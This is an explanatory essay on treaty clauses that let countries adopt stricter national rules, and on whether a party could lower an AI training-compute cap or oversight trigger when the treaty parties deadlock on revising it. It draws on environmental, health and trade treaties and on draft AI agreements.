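# Stricter national measures during treaty deadlock, and what they would mean for AI compute thresholds

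## What is a stricter-measures clause, and what stays in force when revision fails?

A stricter-measures clause is a treaty provision that lets each member country adopt national rules tougher than the treaty requires. Such clauses are common in environmental agreements. They become important when members cannot agree to update a treaty, because a country that wants more protection can still act alone. Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit the computing power a developer may use to train an AI model, and members of such a treaty could similarly fail to agree on updating the limit.

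Article 4(11) of the *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989) is a plain example of a stricter-measures clause. It allows a party, meaning a state or a body such as the European Union that has accepted the Convention as binding, to impose "additional requirements" if they are consistent with the Convention and international law and are intended "better to protect human health and the environment". Under Article 6, a shipment of hazardous waste may not leave until the importing country has consented in writing. A party could also demand a laboratory analysis of every load that crosses its border, but it could not use Article 4(11) to drop the consent requirement.

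Under Article 4(11), nothing in the Convention prevents a party from doing more, but the clause does not exempt the party from its obligations under other treaties, such as trade agreements.

A country that defines hazardous waste more broadly than the Convention may also have to take on extra duties. Under Article 1, a waste counts as hazardous if the exporting, importing or transit country defines it as hazardous in domestic law, even if the Convention's own lists omit it. But when only the importing country defines it that way, Article 6(5) shifts the exporter's notification duties to the importer and the importing state.

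Article 4(11) makes the Basel rules a floor, meaning a standard that parties must meet and may exceed. A ceiling is a standard that national rules may not exceed in strictness. Countries that want goods to move freely between them sometimes agree on ceilings, so that no member can shut out a neighbour's product by demanding more than the common rule. These terms can be confusing when applied to computing power, because a stricter threshold is a lower number. If a treaty sets a floor by banning AI training above 10^25 operations, every party must ban training above that level, and any party may ban it above 10^24.

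### How a standard gets stuck

Treaty drafters usually put numbers and technical lists in an annex, an attachment that binds like the main text but is meant to be easier to change. Article 18 of the Basel Convention limits annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. The conference of the parties, the regular meeting of the member states, has the power to amend them.

The conference must first try for consensus, which in treaty practice means a decision to which no party formally objects. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a three-fourths majority of the parties present and voting can adopt the change. Six months after the official notice, a new or amended annex takes effect for every party that has not declared itself unable to accept it. Changes to the main text are slower because governments must ratify them. Article 4A, an amendment adopted at the conference's third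 meeting, set a deadline of 31 December 1997 for one group of countries to end certain waste exports, but the amendment did not enter into force until 5 December 2019.

Deadlock occurs when the parties cannot reach the agreement needed to revise a standard. Under the Basel rules, slightly more than a quarter of the voting parties can cause it. In a treaty that requires consensus and has no fallback vote, a single party can. The old standard and any stricter-measures clause beside it then stay in force as written. Leaving a list of toxic metals unrevised for a decade may do little harm, since lead is as poisonous as it was, but the same delay would matter more for a limit on AI training.

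### Training compute and the rules built on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

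Lawmakers care about training compute because it is a rough stand-in for dangerous capability, which is hard to write into a statute. Models trained with more compute and more data tend to perform better. Pistillo and colleagues also note that developers cannot train without compute, that they can estimate it before a run begins, and that an outsider can check it afterwards. Because frontier training costs millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

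The same lawyers warn that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms can reduce the amount a capable model needs. They would use a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, and they want a mechanism for updating it. Checking is also weaker in practice than in principle, because the existing American, European and British arrangements all rely on figures that developers report themselves, as Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

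A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal rule applies. The rule may be a cap, which forbids training above the threshold, or an oversight trigger, which leaves that training lawful but attaches duties such as reporting, testing or getting approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap at 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act has an oversight trigger at 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer must, among other things, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents.

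Rules also differ in where they apply. A territorial rule covers training within a country's jurisdiction. For example, it could bar data centres in the country from running training jobs above 10^24 FLOP. A market-access rule covers any model offered in the country, wherever the developer trained it. It could bar companies from selling a model there that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train unless the model has passed a safety test. Caps and triggers can each take either form. Residents can keep using more powerful models from abroad if a cap is purely territorial. A pure market-access rule lets a local laboratory train any model, provided it offers the model only abroad.

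### Why an unrevised number does not stand still

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After one year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP can achieve what used to take 3 × 10^25. After two years, it can achieve what used to take 9 × 10^25. Without any amendment, the treaty now permits models that it would have banned at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant over those two years, the parties would have had to lower the cap to a ninth of its original value, about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

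If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years an unchanged cap *C* permits what once took *C* × *g*^*t*, and holding capability constant requires a cap of *C* / *g*^*t*. With *g* = 3, a new cap would loosen by a factor of about 1.7 even during the six months the Basel Convention requires before a new annex takes effect. The Convention also requires a review of its effectiveness at least every six years. Over six years, an unchanged cap of 10^25 FLOP would come to permit what once took 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

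The factor of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis of 231 models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6 a year, taken from a 2024 study.

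Later estimates of training efficiency are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It measures how much capability rises with compute within families of models that share a training recipe, and attributes the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, but it had only three usable families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the estimates across them ranged from 1 (no progress) to 50.

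At the top end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the models that reach a given capability with the least compute so far. Its estimate of 60× per year depends on subjective weights for different capability levels. MIRI also published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| Yearly factor | Source of the figure | What an unchanged 10^25 cap permits after two years, in FLOP at the start | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
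|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 | Epoch AI, 2024 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 60 | MIRI | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The spread in estimates will not narrow soon, because developers often do not disclose their training compute and benchmarks become outdated too quickly to support long series. In February 2026, Anson Ho surveyed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found error bars from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. Ho guessed a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. In October 2026, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got a factor of about 2.5, but that figure is based mainly on the compute needed to run a model,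 which a training threshold does not count.

So a factor of three is a fairly cautious assumption about training, and no government could write a reliable schedule of cuts into law today. Suppose a country lowered its cap by a factor of three each year while the true rate was ten. After two years it would permit models equivalent to eleven times the original limit. If the true rate was two, the permitted capability would have fallen to less than half its starting level.

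Past rates of algorithmic progress also may not continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from training runs getting bigger, because some innovations help more at larger scale. In one of the paper's comparisons, which Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If these gains depend on growth in compute, a cap that stops that growth would also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes the cap.

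I would not lean on this very hard, and neither does Ho.

The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the results for 10^23 are extrapolations. Ho also points out that capabilities kept rising over the year before his survey without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. A cap on training compute doesn't stop developers from improving their data or from using methods that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, raise a model's performance after training by using more compute on each answer. Scher and colleagues expect models at a fixed scale to keep improving, so their draft restricts research into algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

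### The opposite drift in an oversight trigger

An unrevised oversight trigger has a second, opposite problem. Developers may lawfully exceed it, and they do so more often as training runs grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about a factor of 5 a year for the most compute-intensive models. At that pace, a developer whose largest run takes 10^24 FLOP today will reach 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and cross a 10^25 trigger on the way. A rule written for a handful of frontier models then applies to many ordinary ones, and regulators have more reports to read. Ansari makes this criticism of the EU trigger, which the AI Act allows officials to update but does not tie to any automatic formula.

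Better algorithms also affect a reporting trigger. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model trained two years from now with just under 10^25 FLOP will match one that would take almost 9 × 10^25 FLOP today, and its developer will not have to report it. The same unrevised trigger can therefore seem too low to a government worried about paperwork and too high to one worried about capable models going unreported. The disagreement over a cap is simpler. The capability it permits only rises, while developers who want larger runs press for a higher limit.

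### Is there a compute treaty to revise?

No treaty with a compute threshold is known to be in force as of October 2026. The binding thresholds today are in domestic and EU law. In April 2026 Ansari described international proposals for governing compute as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist.

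The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported it as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The European Parliament has since voted by 455 to 101 in favour of EU ratification. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* explains that the Convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that states must fit their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm. The Convention sets no threshold for training compute, so any account of what a country could do under a compute treaty has to draw on drafts, existing AI law and experience with treaties on other subjects.

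Suppose a party accepted a cap of 10^25 FLOP because of what that much compute could produce when it signed. Two years later, the conference of the parties has failed to agree on a new number, and laboratories can lawfully build what would have taken nine times the limit when the party signed. The party could keep the agreed cap and continue negotiating, or it could lower its own cap to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP while its neighbours continue to train at 10^25. Would the treaty allow the lower cap, and would it make the party any safer?

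## What do existing clauses allow, and on what conditions?

Clauses that allow stricter national measures set very different conditions. A country can give up an ozone-destroying chemical early without giving a reason, but if it closes its borders during an epidemic, it must explain why to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 48 hours.

### Clauses with no condition beyond strictness

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets dates by which countries must stop producing and using chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators. Article 2(11) allows parties to take more stringent measures than the Protocol requires, without conditions. For example, a country can stop using a chemical five years early. The clause's opening word, "notwithstanding", sets aside only the Protocol's own control articles, so the country's trade agreements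 still apply if it also bans imports of the chemical.

CITES (1973), the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, leaves parties just as free to adopt stricter domestic measures. It bans nearly all commercial trade in Appendix I species, which face extinction, and allows exports of Appendix II species with a permit. Under Article XIV(1), a party's domestic measures can go as far as a complete ban on trade. An importing country can therefore turn away an Appendix II animal that arrives with a valid export permit.

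The same article preserves the right to restrict species not on any CITES list. The equivalent in a compute treaty would be a right to regulate AI training that the treaty does not cover.

Article XIV(1) also doesn't require countries to have a particular motive for stricter measures. The CITES Secretariat's *Cooperation between Parties and promotion of multilateral measures* (2007) lists reasons that include protecting a native species and closing loopholes for illegal trade, but also saving on monitoring costs, keeping local producers competitive and avoiding criticism from campaign groups. In a 2012 CITES paper with the same title, a working group chaired by South Africa proposed defining stricter domestic measures as those that aim to conserve species.

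### Consistency, other law, purpose and notice

Later environmental treaties attach more conditions. The London Protocol (1996), which bans the dumping of most waste at sea, lets parties take more stringent measures against pollution if those measures accord with international law (Article 3(4)). The Rotterdam Convention (1998), which lets countries refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides, preserves their right to take action that is more protective of human health and the environment, if it is consistent with the Convention and accords with international law (Article 15(4)). This clause is close to Article 4(11) of the Basel Convention.

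The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000) covers living genetically modified organisms that cross borders. Article 2(4) requires a stricter measure to be consistent with the Protocol's objective as well as its provisions, so an opponent can argue that a measure works against the treaty's purpose even if no article forbids it. The CITES Secretariat quoted this article to its members for comparison.

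The condition about international law is weaker than it looks, because trade agreements bind a country even without it. But it does give other parties a second argument, that a measure which breaks a trade agreement also loses the protection of the clause. This matters because stricter measures often affect imports. The WTO's *Matrix on Trade Measures Pursuant to Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003) covers 14 agreements, including CITES and the Montreal, Basel, Cartagena and Rotterdam agreements.

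A purpose condition, by contrast, concerns why a party adopts a measure. If a Basel party required a laboratory analysis of every load of foreign waste in order to shelter its own recycling firms, the requirement would fail the test in Article 4(11) even if it broke no other rule. Such a motive would be hard to prove, since most governments can name a health benefit.

Treaties usually put duties to notify others in separate articles. Under Article 3 of the Basel Convention, a party has six months after joining to tell the secretariat which additional wastes its own law treats as hazardous, and it must report any significant changes after that. The secretariat passes this information to the other parties, who must make it available to their exporters. Article 5 of the Rotterdam Convention gives a party 90 days to report a national ban or severe restriction on a chemical.

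Notifying other parties of a national measure can also oblige them to help enforce it. Once a Basel party has told the others that it prohibits imports of a hazardous waste, Article 4(1) requires them to stop exports of that waste to it. None of the other stricter-measures clauses described so far does this by itself, and a country with a strict market-access rule for AI models would have good reason to want the same help.

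### The Health Regulations and the WTO food-safety agreement

Two agreements require countries to have evidence for stricter measures. One is the International Health Regulations (2005), WHO's binding rules on the international spread of disease, which aim to control outbreaks without needlessly disrupting travel and trade. WHO issues recommendations during an emergency, and Article 43 sets the conditions under which a country may go beyond them.

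Suppose WHO recommends health checks at airports and a country instead bans all flights from the affected region. The ban must respond to a specific public health risk or a declared international emergency. The government must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence of risk and any specific WHO advice. If the evidence is insufficient, the government may rely on available information from WHO and similar bodies.

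The ban also must not restrict international traffic or intrude on people more than a reasonably available alternative that would achieve the level of health protection the country is aiming for. For example, the ban would not be allowed if testing every passenger would work as well.

Refusing entry, or delaying people or goods by more than 24 hours, generally counts as significant interference with traffic. The government must report such a measure to WHO, with its reasons, within 48 hours of introducing it. WHO shares the information with other countries and may ask the government to reconsider, but cannot overrule the measure. Affected countries can request consultations. The government must review the measure within three months.

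Strict conditions do not guarantee compliance. In February 2020, Habibi and colleagues argued in *Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak* that many countries restricting travel with China were breaking Article 43, because neither the science nor WHO's advice supported the restrictions. Border closures then spread to most of the world.

The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers food safety and animal and plant health. It encourages countries to use international standards, such as the Codex Alimentarius Commission's limits on pesticide residues. Suppose the Codex limit for a pesticide is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of fruit and an importing country wants 0.1. Article 3.3 allows the stricter limit if there is a scientific justification, or if it follows from the level of protection the country has chosen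 under Article 5. In practice both routes require a risk assessment, as the WTO's Appellate Body held in its 1998 ruling on hormone-treated beef.

The country first chooses how much risk it will accept, and it is free to be very cautious. It must then assess the risk from the pesticide and show that the Codex limit allows more risk than it accepts. Under Article 5.5, it may not tolerate far more risk in a comparable case if the difference is arbitrary and results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. A strict limit on a foreign pesticide would look suspicious if the country let its own farmers use a more dangerous one. Finally, Article 5.6 rules out the stricter limit if another reasonably available measure would achieve the same protection while restricting trade significantly less.

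If the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a country to adopt a provisional measure based on the available information. The country must then seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Annex B also requires it to notify other members of a planned regulation that departs from an international standard and may significantly affect trade, normally early enough for them to comment.

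A country would struggle to defend a particular compute threshold under rules like these, because estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 60. It could show that an old threshold had become too loose much more easily than it could show that 10^24 FLOP was the right number. Such evidence would support a provisional measure with a review date better than a permanent one.

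| Clause | Consistent with the treaty | Accords with other international law | Protective purpose | Notice to others | Scientific justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol 2(11) | – | – | – | – | – |
| CITES XIV(1) | – | – | – | Recommended by resolution | – |
| AI convention 22 | – | – | "Wider" protection | – | – |
| London Protocol 3(4) | – | Yes | Against pollution | – | – |
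| Basel Convention 4(11) | Yes | Yes | Health and environment | In Articles 3 and 4(1) | – |
| Rotterdam Convention 15(4) | Yes | Yes | Health and environment | In Article 5 | – |
| Cartagena Protocol 2(4) | Yes, and with its objective | Yes | Biological diversity | – | – |
| Health Regulations 43 | Yes, with listed exceptions | Yes | Specific health risk | Within 48 hours if it disrupts traffic | Yes |
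| SPS 3.3 | Yes | – | Human, animal or plant health | In Annex B | Yes |

A dash means the clause itself sets no such condition. Other parts of the same treaty may still require a party to report its laws.

### A ceiling for foreign ships

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), by contrast, restricts stricter national rules for foreign ships in a country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through these waters. Article 21(1) lets the coastal state regulate that passage, for example to prevent collisions and pollution. But under Article 21(2) its rules may not apply to the design, construction, crewing or equipment of foreign ships unless they give effect to generally accepted international rules or standards. For example, a country worried about oil spills cannot make a passing foreign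 tanker have a stronger hull than those international rules or standards require.

Negotiators chose a ceiling here because a ship cannot change its hull between one country's waters and the next. A tanker may pass a dozen coasts on one voyage, and if each coastal state set its own design rules, the ship would have to satisfy all of them at once, though two of them might conflict. A state beside a busy shipping lane could also close it in practice by demanding equipment that few ships carry. Countries with large navies and merchant fleets wanted protection from both problems.

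The ceiling applies only in limited cases, however. Under Article 211(2), a country's pollution rules for ships flying its own flag must be at least as effective as the international ones, so they can be stricter. Article 211(3) also recognises that countries may set special pollution requirements for ships entering their ports, as long as they publicise them. A coastal state can therefore require a stronger hull on a tanker that is coming in to dock, though not on one that is only sailing past.

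A training run stays in its data centres, so a territorial rule on AI training creates little of the difficulty that justified Article 21(2). Market-access rules are more like port-entry rules. A developer can stay out of one strict market, but it may find it hard to build a model that meets the conflicting requirements of many markets.

### Wider protection in the AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, follows the permissive model. Under Article 22, nothing in the Convention limits a party's ability to grant wider protection than the Convention provides. The clause does not require a party to meet an evidence test or notify anyone.

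In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) applies Article 22 to domestic law and binding international instruments, whether existing or future. Its example is putting a person in a more favourable position than the Convention would. The report is useful background but, by its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation.

It is unclear whether a lower compute threshold would count as wider protection. The wording is broad enough to include one, but the report's example concerns the position of an individual, while a threshold protects the public at large. The Convention also sets no numerical threshold that a national one could be stricter than.

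A more basic problem is that Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use from the Convention's scope, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training happens before a model is available to anyone. A party that capped training would therefore be regulating an activity the Convention mostly doesn't cover, and would have little need for Article 22.

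Article 16(4) is more useful for released models. It requires each party to assess for itself the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe advises reserving bans for unacceptable risks and pairing them with a review procedure, so that a government can lift a ban once the risk has fallen.

The Convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it and a further three months have passed. The European Parliament has voted in favour, which gives the EU's member governments the consent they need to complete the EU's ratification. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office publishes the current list of ratifications.

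### Do the clauses create a right or confirm one?

If stricter-measures clauses only confirm a freedom that states already have, a party to a treaty without such a clause can still tighten its rules.

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 is the classic authority for the view that a country may set stricter rules than a treaty requires. In it, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. A country that agrees to a training cap of 10^25 FLOP has promised to stop larger training runs but not to allow all smaller ones, so on this view it may set a lower cap whenever it likes.

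Treaty drafters often write as if states already had the right to take stricter measures. Under the CITES clause, the treaty "shall in no way affect" that right, and the Rotterdam and Cartagena clauses are similar. The preamble to the Basel Convention recognises a sovereign right to ban foreign hazardous waste. The Montreal wording, under which parties "may" do more, reads more like a grant of permission, but few would infer that parties would otherwise have had to keep damaging the ozone layer for as long as the treaty allowed.

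Not all lawyers accept the *Lotus* starting point. Bruno Simma, then a judge at the International Court of Justice, criticised it in a declaration attached to the court's 2010 opinion on Kosovo. He considered it outdated to treat whatever international law does not prohibit as permitted.

Another, more practical objection is that a treaty can be a bargain. Exporting countries may have accepted costly permits because they expected access to foreign markets in return. A national court read CITES along these lines in a case that the CITES Secretariat described in 2007. It found that the treaty aims to permit controlled, sustainable trade in certain species. The court reasoned that if CITES banned trade, there would have been no need to recognise stricter domestic measures expressly. Without a clause allowing stricter measures, an importing country would have to answer the charge that its ban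 breaks the bargain.

Some clauses clearly create a right. Article 43 of the Health Regulations, for example, lets countries take certain measures that other articles would otherwise prohibit. Article 3.3 of the SPS agreement is harder to classify because members agreed to base their rules on international standards but kept the freedom to exceed them.

I think whether a treaty needs a clause allowing stricter national measures depends on what else it contains. If the treaty sets only a minimum, a party could exceed it anyway, and the clause just saves it from having to argue the point. But stricter measures might breach a treaty that also promises something to exporters or travellers, so a party would be unwise to rely on the treaty's silence there instead of an explicit clause.

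Even when a clause only confirms a right, states can disagree about how far that right extends. In a proposal to CITES titled *Interpretation of Article XIV, paragraph 1*, France argued that the clause recognises each state's sovereignty over its own resources. France concluded that countries should be free to protect species on their own territory but should adopt stricter measures on foreign species only in special circumstances, such as confirmed fraudulent trade. An importing country could reply that it is also sovereign over its own market. The CITES Secretariat accepted both points, recognising that each party decides what it will allow people to sell and buy, and that each decision can narrow other parties' options.

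### How exporting countries object under CITES

CITES has the longest record of such disputes, partly because stricter measures are common there. Among the parties that reported for 2003 and 2004, 75% had stricter rules on trade in listed species, 65% on possession, 60% on capture or harvesting and 55% on transport, according to the CITES Secretariat.

Both exporting and importing countries use the freedom to adopt stricter measures under CITES. The Secretariat's *Mesures internes plus strictes* (2006) gives the examples of Brazil, India and Kenya, which had banned commercial exports of wild animals. EU members, the United States and Japan required import permits for at least some Appendix II species, which CITES does not require. Australia wanted proof that the exporting country had a management plan, and it refused caviar imports for lack of it.

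Some exporting countries told the Secretariat that importers should not go beyond the Convention or against the decisions of its conference. They lose income from a trade that CITES permits, and they lose some control over how they manage their own wildlife. Several importing countries answered that they need stricter rules when an exporter cannot, or seems unable to, show that the trade is harmless to the species.

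The CITES Secretariat often sided with the exporters. When campaigners pressed the EU to ban imports of wild birds permanently, the Secretariat urged the EU to work through CITES instead. It warned that a ban could harm sustainable trade in developing countries while giving breeders inside the EU a better market.

The exporters' main procedural request has been early notice. In 1987 the parties to CITES adopted Resolution Conf. 6.7, *Interpretation of Article XIV, paragraph 1, of the Convention*. It recommends that a party planning stricter measures on a foreign species make every reasonable effort to notify the countries where the species lives, as early as possible before adopting the measures, and then consult any that ask. Another resolution recommends sending details of stricter measures to the Secretariat.

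Neither is binding, and the CITES Secretariat found in 2007 that parties followed them inconsistently. Some parties seemed to treat talks with non-governmental organisations as a substitute for talks with the governments concerned. In 2012, the CITES working group noted that the website still had no comprehensive list of stricter measures.

Attempts to tighten the conditions have had limited success. France proposed rewriting Resolution Conf. 6.7, but in 2012 the working group still listed that resolution without the "Rev." that marks an amended text. In 2007 the parties agreed to review their stricter measures. The original decision, given in the CITES Secretariat report *Cooperation between Parties and promotion of multilateral measures*, covered only whether the measures were effective. The parties later changed the wording to "effective and necessary". Each party still reviews its own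 measures, "as and when appropriate".

In its 2007 advice, the Secretariat also says that a party may consider acting alone if a multilateral process does not work or works very slowly. The party should consult the countries affected, keep the measure as narrow as possible and treat it as temporary. Article XIV makes a stricter measure lawful under CITES, but the Secretariat adds that other countries are more likely to accept it as legitimate if they had a say and if it seems fair and consistent with the treaty's purpose.

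Under CITES, countries that fish the same stock of sturgeon or paddlefish set export quotas. If one country cuts its quota under a stricter domestic measure, the others don't gain any extra allowance and don't have to match the cut. A compute treaty with national quotas would need to settle the same point, or one country's cut could allow others to increase their quotas.

Consultation has not ended the arguments. In August 2026, Smit (2026) reported in *EU trophy ban puts Namibia's wildlife gains at risk* that Pohamba Shifeta, Namibia's former tourism minister, thought the country's long dispute with European policymakers over hunting trophy imports was far from over. A week later, the Namibian Chamber of Environment criticised France's plan to restrict trophies from certain species, as Steynberg (2026) reported in *France's trophy import ban slammed*. France had once asked CITES to discourage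 stricter rules on other countries' wildlife.

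## Could a country lower its own compute threshold under an AI treaty?

On the *Lotus* view, a country that has promised to ban AI training above 10^25 FLOP needs no stricter-measures clause to ban it above 10^24 on its own territory. The same goes for an oversight trigger, since a duty to collect reports on runs above 10^25 does not prevent the country from collecting reports on runs above 10^24.

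A national threshold has to be lower than the treaty's when both are counted by the treaty's method. Scher and colleagues count operations as 16-bit equivalents or in the developer's chosen number format, whichever total is higher. The draft treaty for a global compute cap that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023 counts 32-bit operations. If a national law counted only 32-bit operations, a developer training in 8-bit or 16-bit formats could stay under a national cap of 10^24 while exceeding a treaty cap of 10^25.

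### Promises that a lower cap could break

A clause allowing stricter national measures matters more when the treaty also promises something to developers or to other countries. If a treaty gave developers a right to train any model below the cap, a country couldn't waive that right the way it could waive one of its own, because the right would belong to the developers.

Article IV(3) of the draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to such a right. It allows parties, and entities within their jurisdiction, to conduct runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval from the treaty's technical body. A laboratory could cite this to challenge a national cap of 10^21 FLOP. The more natural reading is that the article exempts small runs only from the technical body's oversight and approval, and national governments remain free to regulate them.

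Under Article VIII(2) of the same draft, however, research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general capabilities. A national cap low enough to stop a hospital from training a diagnostic model would be hard to reconcile with that paragraph. The government could avoid the problem by exempting such models from its cap, as Article IV(4) allows the technical body to exempt them from the treaty's cap.

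Promises of access to chips raise a similar problem. Under Article VI(4)(a), sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval. Suppose a country with a cap of 10^23 also refuses to sell chips to any party that allows training runs up to 10^24. It could argue that the presumption only governs how the technical body treats a proposed sale and does not oblige anyone to sell. The buyer could answer that the presumption means little if each seller may add its own conditions. An express clause would strengthen the seller's case, but only if it covered exports as well as training.

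Some proposals would create an international laboratory, and the country hosting it would have less freedom than others to lower its own threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind, including one by Tolga Bilge. Under Bilge's proposal, only a joint laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the host country then banned all training above 10^23 FLOP on its territory, it would close the laboratory it had agreed to host.

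The last difficulty is that a market-access rule could keep out a model that a company trained lawfully abroad, perhaps with the treaty inspectors' written approval. Scher and colleagues include no duty to admit approved models, but their preamble includes the aim of preserving access to the benefits of AI. The exporting country could rely on that aim as well as on trade law.

### A cut that one member vetoes

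Scher and colleagues would give control of the thresholds to a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General. This body would sit under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council could admit other countries, but a country without a seat would have no vote on the cap.

The Director-General may change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus, which gives each member a veto.

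Suppose the technical body tests a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that it can do something dangerous. On 1 March the Director-General cuts the cap from 10^24 to 10^23, and every party must ban runs above the new level. The United States supports the cut and China vetoes it, though their roles could be reversed. The cut lapses by 31 March at the latest, and the cap returns to 10^24.

The cut might lapse sooner. One paragraph of Article III keeps emergency changes in effect for thirty days, but another gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. The draft does not specify which paragraph prevails, or whether the Director-General could announce the same cut again on 1 April. A second announcement would have no effect if a veto applies immediately. Otherwise, the Director-General could renew a rejected cut every month, and China alone probably could not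 dismiss the Director-General, because the Council acts by consensus.

A thirty-day ban does little by itself. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres) can perform 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. A developer with that many chips could wait for the lower threshold to lapse and finish a run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP in the first week of April.

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But the rule also lets any Council member veto a cut, which does more damage than blocking an increase if algorithms keep improving. If the draft's restrictions on research failed and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, training under the same cap would be 27 times as efficient by the first review conference, three years after the agreement enters into force. A formal amendment could be vetoed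 too, because it also requires consensus in the Council. Parties outside the Council can only send recommendations, which the Council need not adopt.

### What a party could still do at home

Suppose Canada has no seat on the Council. In March it had to ban runs above 10^23, so it already has a domestic rule at that level. Article IV only requires parties to prohibit runs above the threshold, and nothing in the draft obliges Canada to repeal its rule when the international cut lapses. Canada could therefore have a stricter law than the treaty requires by keeping its existing rule.

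Canada would be changing its own law, and every other party could still train up to 10^24. An opponent might argue that Canada is evading Article III because it sets out the only way to change a threshold, but these facts make that argument weak. Still, none of the draft's fifteen articles settles the point with an express clause on stricter national measures.

Canada would also need to consider the draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, or further training of an existing model. Any training of a model built before the agreement counts as post-training. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP existed by mid-2025. If Canada lowered only the main cap, a laboratory could use as much compute to improve one of those models as to build a new one from scratch. To keep the original ratio between the two limits, Canada would have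 to cut the post-training limit to 10^22 FLOP.

Canada could not impose its lower threshold on other countries. Article XII authorises sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, but only against AI development that violates the agreement, and a foreign run of 4 × 10^23 would again comply. Withdrawal would make Canada's position worse. A party that leaves must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it can no longer hold the others to the 10^24 cap.

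### The inspectors' power to refuse

The United States and China have a much stronger option than Canada. Under Article IV(2)(b), a run above 10^22 FLOP may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have both approved it in writing. Either side may withhold approval or require changes, and the draft does not list permissible grounds for doing so.

In the example of the vetoed cut, China stopped the technical body from lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^23. American inspectors could still refuse each run above 10^23 in every country, including China. The cap would formally remain at 10^24, but nobody could lawfully carry out a run between the two numbers. Chinese inspectors could do the same if the United States had cast the veto, so either country can in effect tighten the cap for all parties without a vote.

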